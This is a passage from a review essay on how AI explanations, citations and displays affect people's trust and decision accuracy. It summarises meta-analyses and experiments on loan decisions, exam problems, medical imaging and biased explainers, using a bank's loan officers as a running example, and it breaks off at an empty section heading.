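Before our bank tests explanations on its own officers, it could look at how other people have performed with them. Several researchers have pooled earlier experiments in meta-analyses, which calculate an average effect across many studies and measure how much the effect varies between them.

### Averages across many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, and "weak" seems more accurate. The correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

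Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on how often people made the right decision. Haag compared people who had an AI's answer and an explanation with people who had no help, and with people who had only the answer. The second comparison is more useful here because it separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

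Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did something similar for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 420 mostly newer papers.

Haag, like Vaccaro and colleagues, measures effects in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g. If accuracy among officers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means an improvement of about 5 points. The last column of the table, I², estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

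| Comparison | Source | Average effect | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability and trust | Atf and Lewis | r = 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 78% |
| AI with explanation, against no help | Haag | g = 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI with explanation, against the AI's answer alone | Haag | g = 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |
| Person with AI, against the person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | g = 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 94% |
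| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | g = −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 98% |
| Person with generative AI, against the person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | g = 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 93% |
| Person with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | g = −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 94% |

Most of the benefit in Haag's analysis seems to come from the AI's answer rather than its explanations. If our officers' accuracy varies by 10 points, explanations would raise it by less than 1 point. Some people in the comparison group saw a confidence score along with the AI's answer, so explanations might look slightly better when compared with the answer alone.

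Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants. The average benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07 and the interval included zero.

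Explanations probably made little difference to accuracy in most of the studies. The small average doesn't seem to come mainly from large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others, because when Haag removed five unusual results, I² fell from 50 to 15 per cent while the average stayed at about 0.10. The type of explanation didn't clearly matter. Feature attributions averaged 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

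Haag measures overall accuracy, though, which could hide a trade-off like the one in the hundred loan files, where explanations led our officer to accept both more right advice and more wrong advice.

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, and they suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention. Their 2026 results are more encouraging, as people improved more over working alone when the generative AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

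Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ in many ways from experiments without them. A gain over people working alone could also mean that people accepted more answers from a good AI without getting better at judging them. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some mistakes.

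### Agreeing more often, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted that explanations in earlier experiments had improved people's decisions only when the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In that situation, people can do better just by agreeing with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that people would gain nothing by agreeing with it every time. They tested it on three sets of questions, including problems from the law-school admission test. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite this as one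 of the results that led researchers to ask both how much people trust an AI and whether that trust is warranted.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment came before today's language models, which can write a fluent case for almost any answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive writing influences people more in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each of 320 people judged 20 cases, deciding either whether someone in a census earned more than a certain amount or whether a school student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

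Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and be less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but the only clear difference was between the neutral explanation and the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. It also slowed their decisions.

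An exploratory analysis helps explain why people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. With the prediction alone, people followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. With explanations, they followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and in some groups the increase was larger for wrong predictions. About 23 per cent of people beat the AI's accuracy with the two persuasive versions, compared with 30 per cent with the prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

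In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest why explanations can both help and harm. They had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and the AI showed some of them how each fact had influenced its recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who saw it as more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for its wrong one. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude were more likely to abandon right answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI was right.

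This seems plausible for our officer. The bar chart might help her spot a mistake, but it might also make her feel that the AI's assessment is thorough and that the AI will be to blame for any bad loan. But the evidence for these intermediate steps is weaker than it looks, because Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw an explanation but couldn't control how much each person trusted the AI or whom that person held responsible.

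### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

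Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers, and another also saw the model's full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what many commercial products show. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments on both sides.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
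|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Answer and full trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Other figures in the paper imply slightly different results, with people accepting about 53 per cent of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 55 per cent when they saw the trace.

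Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. However, "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, falls when people also see the trace because they accept more right answers and just as many wrong ones. If people were shown 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, those who saw only the answers would accept 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 answers they accepted (47 per cent) would be wrong. Those who also saw the trace would accept 75 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 54 of 129 (42 per cent) would be wrong.

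A bank could reasonably care about either measure. False trust shows how likely an accepted recommendation is to be wrong, and the share of wrong answers that people accept shows how many of the AI's mistakes the bank's officers will let through. By the second measure, the one-sided argument was the worst explanation and the two-sided one was the best.

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided arguments did, although they say only the two-sided arguments really improved it. People who saw only the answers accepted right ones about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and this gap grew to 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. Both helped people accept more right answers, but only the two-sided arguments also helped them reject more wrong ones. A bank that loses far more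 on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would probably prefer the two-sided arguments.

All these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements and the main text reports no significance tests. The acceptance rate for wrong answers differed by 7 points between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone, which could easily be due to chance.

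People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the one-sided argument, which was also the explanation they liked best. In 83 per cent of cases, they said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it. They said the same of the actual trace in only 56.5 per cent of cases. People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent). A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, at least with an AI that is wrong half the time.

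### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Explanations sometimes help a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues describe three experiments with university students, including one in which explanations clearly helped.

In the first study, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completes a pattern. They answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent but barely changed their average confidence. The explanation then raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

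There was no sign that the explanations helped when the AI was wrong. On puzzles where the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, students chose the right answer 34 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation.

A second experiment used harder puzzles and 100 students in five groups. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten. Students without AI got 24.6 per cent right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve scores. Students with written explanations corrected 16 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. The differences in error correction between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

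The third experiment used logic questions from the law-school admission test, with 80 students in four groups. The AI again answered about six in ten questions correctly.

| What students saw | Correct answers overall | Right AI answers they accepted | Wrong AI answers they corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
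| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the AI's explanations, students scored higher than the AI itself, which scored 60 per cent. They also scored 24 points higher than with the AI's answer alone. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones, and students improved at both, gaining about 16 points from the first and 8 from the second.

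The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, which had a discouraging result. Newer language models may therefore write explanations that help people more than the ones used in that experiment. But the new experiment had only 20 students per group and ten questions, and even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

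Explanations helped with law questions but not with puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a written explanation suits a written problem. A student can compare each step of a legal explanation with the argument on the page, but with a puzzle she has to turn a sentence about rows and shapes back into a picture before she can judge it. This idea is sensible, but the experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the written explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 produced those for the law questions, so the law explanations may just have been better.

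### Doctors and other professionals

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online participants, who may judge explanations differently from professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that interprets medical images. Results for trust were positive in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and results for decisions were positive in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two had positive results, and two found that explanations made things worse.

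These counts give weak and strong studies equal weight. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

Some of the positive results also have little to do with explanations. For example, Ud Din and colleagues count as positive a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The prediction clearly helped, but the further increase with the explanation was not statistically significant. Counting this study as evidence for explanations credits them with an improvement that came mostly from the prediction.

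In another of the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with highlighted images during their normal work, but they did not change their diagnoses. A busy doctor who has already made up her mind may ignore both the AI's answer and the explanation. Laboratory experiments may miss this problem because participants have little to do except consider the AI's answer.

More detail can also be harmful. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate, but trust did not change. In another study, researchers chose cases that the AI had got wrong, and clinicians followed the AI in 86 per cent of them.

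Both studies with positive safety results used displays meant to prevent uncritical acceptance. One deliberately added friction. The other gave contrasting explanations, which the review calls "judicial" and which sound similar to Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments. A similar idea did well with both clinicians and high school graduates, which is encouraging, although the evidence in each case is thin.

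Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested explanations on eight sleep specialists doing their usual job of marking brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The specialists worked alone, with an AI that showed only its answers, or with a transparent version that also showed which signals had mattered and how confident the AI was. They had the AI's help either from the start or only when they checked their finished work.

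When the specialists used the AI as a final check, they identified individual disruptions about 30 per cent better with the transparent version than with the version that showed only answers. A specialist who has already marked a recording can compare her own judgement with the AI's, which might make its reasons more useful. But the transparent version and the final check both took more time, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight said they were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

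This is one of the more promising results for professionals, but it comes from only eight people. The confidence scores may also have helped more than the explanations did. Kraft and colleagues judged performance partly against the same clinical standard they had trained the AI on, which favours people who agree with the AI.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The account with the best experimental support is that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how easy checking was in a series of maze experiments, and over-reliance changed as a result. The results on law-school questions fit this account because students could compare the AI's reasoning with the text. The brain-scan results also fit, because a highlighted region shows a surgeon which part of the scan the AI used but doesn't confirm what is there.

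Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't solve, yet overall accuracy was 60 per cent with the trace and 54 per cent with the answer alone. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting more of them indiscriminately wouldn't have raised accuracy. If the difference is real, the trace must have helped participants judge the answers. People may be able to notice a skipped step in an argument they couldn't have written themselves.

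The benefit also seemed to depend on how well people knew the problem. When they said they had no idea how to solve it, they judged 59 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 47 per cent without an explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 64 per cent correctly with the trace and 80 per cent without an explanation. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that a loan officer may need an explanation least for the applications she understands best.

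The task clearly matters, but it is less clear which feature of it is responsible. Haag suggests that explanations work when their form suits the decision, an idea called cognitive fit theory. This could explain why no type of explanation was best overall. However, Haag didn't test the idea, and it is too easy to blame every failure on poor fit after the fact. The theory would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which explanations would work for a new task and an experiment confirmed the prediction.

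There is strong evidence that people's own skill affects how well they use AI. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37).

One set of experiments used the same display for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

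But skilled people may benefit less from *explanations*. Kraft and colleagues cite 2023 research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and made no significant difference to experienced ones. An experienced loan officer might therefore use the AI's recommendations better than a new colleague but benefit less from its explanations.

Incentives matter too, but they can't explain most of these results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, whether or not people saw explanations. Cohen and colleagues paid students the same amount for each right answer on puzzles and law questions, so pay can't explain why explanations helped with only one of the two tasks. Palod and colleagues also paid for correct judgements, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers. A bonus may persuade people to check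 an answer, but it won't help much if they don't know how.

Another possibility is that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis learned the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. When the AI gave explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the average effect was positive (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

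It makes sense that feedback would help. If our officer sees that the AI is often wrong when it gives a short time in the job as the reason, she can learn to be wary of that explanation. But the second interval includes zero, and none of the experiments compared people with and without feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

Marusich and colleagues' experiment is also some evidence against the idea. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy. But 20 cases may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained no pattern worth learning.

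Feedback is especially slow for our bank, which may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. It could instead train its officers on old loans and reveal the outcome after each decision. If it gave some officers the explanations during training and others only the AI's recommendations, it would also learn whether the explanations helped.

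## How biased sources and biased explanations change trust

A biased AI repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake about the same kind of person, so a loan officer who trusts it may keep rejecting applicants who would have repaid. Bias can enter at any point between the data and the user, and researchers have tested how it affects trust at several of those points.

### A lending model that favoured men

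In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice that a lending model is unfair and how noticing affects their trust. They trained the model on census data in which men were far more likely than women to have high incomes. The model recommended loans for 24 per cent of the men in a test set and 1.4 per cent of the women.

In the first study, 438 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, saw seven examples of the model's recommendations. Three were about men, three were about women, and the last compared a man and a woman who matched in age, education, occupation and working hours but received different recommendations. Each participant saw one of six displays, which differed in design but were otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them.

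| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP chart with stacked steps | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP chart with a single divided bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Graphs of how the output changes with each input | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors, a set of if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

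The understanding score counts right answers to questions about the model, while the trust and perceived bias scores come from people's opinions. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to be the reason, because understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers took perceived bias into account. A bank that chose the display with the highest trust score would have picked the graphs, whose users noticed the least bias and had nearly the lowest understanding scores.

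Three follow-up experiments with 380 people tested cause and effect. In the first, Kaufman and colleagues added explicit figures to the graphs. Understanding rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In the second, they replaced the model with one that recommended loans at similar rates for men and women, and for younger and older people. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 and trust rose by 0.44, which shows that a clear explanation doesn't make people suspicious of every model. The fairer model was nearly as accurate, at 79.0 per cent compared with 81.4 for the original.

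The third experiment kept the unfair model and changed only the display. One version lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, although people understood the model almost equally well with both versions. An explanation designed to hide unfairness can therefore lead people to trust a model somewhat more than they should.

All these trust scores come from questionnaires, so they don't show whether people would have rejected more of the unfair recommendations. The bias was also unusually easy to spot, because sex was one of only five inputs on the screen and most people have heard of sex discrimination. Some participants even called the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. Our officer may react less strongly to a bar for postcode unless she knows which groups live where.

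What people stood to gain affected their trust more than the display did. Participants who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them, trusted it much more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and perceived much less bias. The researchers couldn't assign these beliefs, so some people may have expected a loan because they already trusted the model. Still, applicants a bank has approved are probably poor judges of whether its AI is fair. These results fit with *Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in which Yuan, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 users and 15 engineers and found that trust in a biased AI depended largely on how much was at stake and how personally relevant the matter was.

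### Explaining before or after the output

The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024), 303 people used an AI that was either biased or unbiased, with explanations before its output, after it, or both. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations afterwards seemed better when it wasn't.

One possible reason is that an early explanation can warn people before the output influences them. If the officer learns that the vendor had data on very few self-employed borrowers, she can keep this in mind when she reads a self-employed applicant's risk score. If she reads the score first, she may have partly decided before she learns about the limited data.

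A bank can't easily use this finding to choose when to give an explanation, because it often doesn't know whether its AI is biased. It could compromise by giving explanations at both times. People who saw both tended to report better-calibrated trust whether or not the AI was biased, although the repetition was a drawback. But they were judging for themselves how well their trust matched the AI's performance, and they may have been wrong.

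### Explainers that favour certain words and positions

An explainer can have biases that the model doesn't share. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases in six feature attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients. They needed texts in which no word was a better clue to the label than any other, so they made strings of 20 items, such as full stops and commas in random order, and labelled the strings at random. They then trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each on these strings. The models did no better than chance, because there was nothing to learn.

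For each string, the researchers recorded which item the explainer scored highest. An unbiased explainer should choose each of the 20 positions about equally often. The researchers measured how far each explainer was from that even pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. On the strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first position. LIME scored 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT.

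Explanations of ModernBERT, the newer model, were usually less biased towards particular positions but more biased towards particular words or punctuation marks.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion scores, were close to zero for all six methods, so they didn't reveal how biased plain gradients were. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these scores can't detect such biases when a model has failed to learn its task. The test may underestimate the scores a little, though, because it measured changes in the probability of the correct label. With random labels, rises and falls would tend to cancel out in the average.

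The researchers also tested real sentences. Each text contained three sentences that either all described a cause or all did not, and the researchers arranged each set in all six possible orders. Both models learned to tell the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. If position made no difference, the sentence with the highest-scoring word should have come first, second and third equally often. For BERT, the explanations gave the highest score to a word in the last sentence disproportionately often, especially in texts that described no causes.

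In all six comparisons on the made-up strings, the explainer that differed most from the others was also the most biased towards certain positions. A bank that runs several explainers therefore has some reason to doubt the one that differs most from the rest, although the others may share a flaw.

Kamp and colleagues didn't test how these biases affect users, but the danger probably depends on which words the explainer highlights. Suppose the bank's AI reads a letter from the applicant. If the explainer highlights "Dear", the officer will see that something is wrong. If it is biased towards the last sentence, and that sentence mentions a recent change of job, she will probably accept the job change as the reason. She is much less likely to notice this second bias, even though it may be smaller.

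An explainer can also be less accurate for some groups than for others, and a good average can hide this. If the bank's explainer works badly for self-employed applicants, the officer will often read the wrong reasons for refusing them, in charts that look as neat as everyone else's. If the model is also worse at assessing the self-employed, her explanations will be least reliable where she most needs to catch mistakes. The bank can check whether its explainer has this problem by running its faithfulness tests separately for each group.

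### Who is speaking, and what the answer cites

An explanation can gain authority from the person or machine that seems to have written it, or from the documents it cites. People can be wrong about who or what wrote it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, most people said an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the explanation.

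Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar confusion when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated the supporting details in its answers as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached them, some because the answer cited sources and others because it set out steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. Another thought the explanations described "how a normal person would reach the answer".

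Knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less. Kaufman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may prefer an AI's recommendations to a human's even when they consider the AI less morally trustworthy.

Kim and colleagues tested citations by asking 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

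| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's results on right and wrong answers. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

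Sources alone gave the best overall result, but only because Theta was so often wrong. If people kept agreeing with right and wrong answers at these rates, adding an explanation to the sources would improve overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most banks wouldn't buy an AI less accurate than that. But the explanation would still lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes, which could be expensive for a lender.

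People rarely opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and in about three quarters of the cases with sources, people answered without opening any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them, and 19.5 per cent when there were no links. Opening a source seems to have helped, but people chose whether to do it, so those who did may just have been more careful. Participants in the earlier study opened sources much more often, possibly because a researcher was watching.

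When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links to sources also raised people's average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43.

This is worrying because the experiment used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, and everyday AI answers may not. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that answers from popular AI search engines often contained inaccurate citations and statements their sources didn't support. They also cite a case study by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT invented medical references.

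Kim and colleagues didn't test bad citations, but their results suggest that someone who opens a link and finds that the page doesn't support the claim may reject the answer. In the experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. Someone who never opens the link can't tell a good citation from a bad one, so a bad one may make the answer more convincing. If the bank's AI cites the payment record, it should link the officer directly to the relevant line, and the bank should check how often that line supports the claim.

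Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers visibly contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

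Only three questions had contradictions, and those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Even so, a developer who edits explanations to make them read more smoothly could remove a useful warning without correcting the answer. Highlighting the contradiction would be better, since about 70 per cent of people still accepted the wrong answer when the evidence against it was on the screen.

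### First impressions

Users have biases too, and one of the simplest comes from the order in which they see an AI's successes and failures. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, varied this order. People who saw the AI do well early on understood its strengths better, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what it could do.

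Banks could easily create the first problem by accident, because it seems sensible to introduce an AI on simple applications from salaried employees. The officer may then carry her good first impression over to self-employed applicants, for whom the AI is less reliable. Starting with the AI's worst failures could make her ignore good advice for months. Training her from the first day on files that mix successes and failures in realistic proportions seems safer than either approach.

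### Faith in numbers

Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily protect people from being too easily impressed by its explanations. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without an AI background three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, and another described its moves without giving reasons. The third displayed numbers estimating how useful each possible move would be, and chose the move with the highest number.

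People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, and those with one were more prone to this. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) discusses the reasons they gave. People who knew about AI associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of the ones they saw. People without that background reasoned that anything so hard to understand must be intelligent.

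The numbers were faithful, since they determined what the robot did. But they didn't show why one move was better than another, so viewers had little basis for judging whether the robot had chosen well. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have followed the robot's advice. It still gives a bank a reason not to let its data scientists decide alone which display the loan officers will see, because the data scientists may be the people most impressed by numbers.

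### When the user learns from the explanation

Explanations can change what people believe about the world as well as what they think of the AI. In the first of two studies in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people played an investment game with borrowers from an earlier experiment. They read ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient or competitive they were, and decided whether to risk 10 units of money. Those who did ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise.

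Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone, then about 20 others with an AI's predictions. Half also saw LIME charts with the predictions. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again, without help.

| What people saw in the middle stage | Right decisions before | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME chart | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

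The charts made people's decisions worse. They showed that highly competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, which participants already tended to believe, and participants then gave this trait too much weight. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants who saw the charts overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for those who didn't. Participants with charts made the right decision for 53.5 per cent of these borrowers, while those without charts did so for 78.9 per cent.

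The AI's prediction had already accounted for competitiveness. People who saw a long bar for it and marked the borrower down again were counting the same evidence twice, much like the officer in Kong and colleagues' model. Our officer could make this mistake even with an accurate chart. If the AI recommends approval despite two missed payments, she may see the bar for missed payments and refuse anyway.

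The charts also had a lasting effect, but mainly where they confirmed what people already thought. Before seeing the AI, participants gave the most weight to a borrower's agreeableness. The charts showed that this hardly mattered, and participants gave it about 45 per cent less weight while the charts were visible. Once the charts were gone, they went back to weighting agreeableness as they had before, but they continued to give extra weight to competitiveness.

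A question about the AI's accuracy would have missed all this, because people with and without charts expected it to be about equally accurate.

For the second study, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 property professionals, who estimated prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Those who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs about what features such as a balcony were worth by €299 on average, compared with about €165 for those who saw only the AI's predictions. When the professionals were confident in a belief, SHAP values that pointed in the same direction as the belief influenced them about three times as strongly as those that pointed the other way. When they weren't confident, the direction made no clear difference.

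Seeing SHAP values also affected how the experts judged another market. The values had shown that flats in Frankfurt and Cologne were more expensive in districts with many Green voters. The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, a very different city in eastern Germany, without any help. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. Overall, the experts who had seen SHAP values were not significantly more or less accurate.

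If the bank's AI penalises certain postcodes and the chart shows this, an officer who finds it unfair can object, but one who takes it as useful information about who repays may start to penalise those postcodes herself, perhaps even in mortgage applications that the AI doesn't assess. Replacing the AI with a fairer one wouldn't undo what she had learned.

### When an explanation exposes a bias

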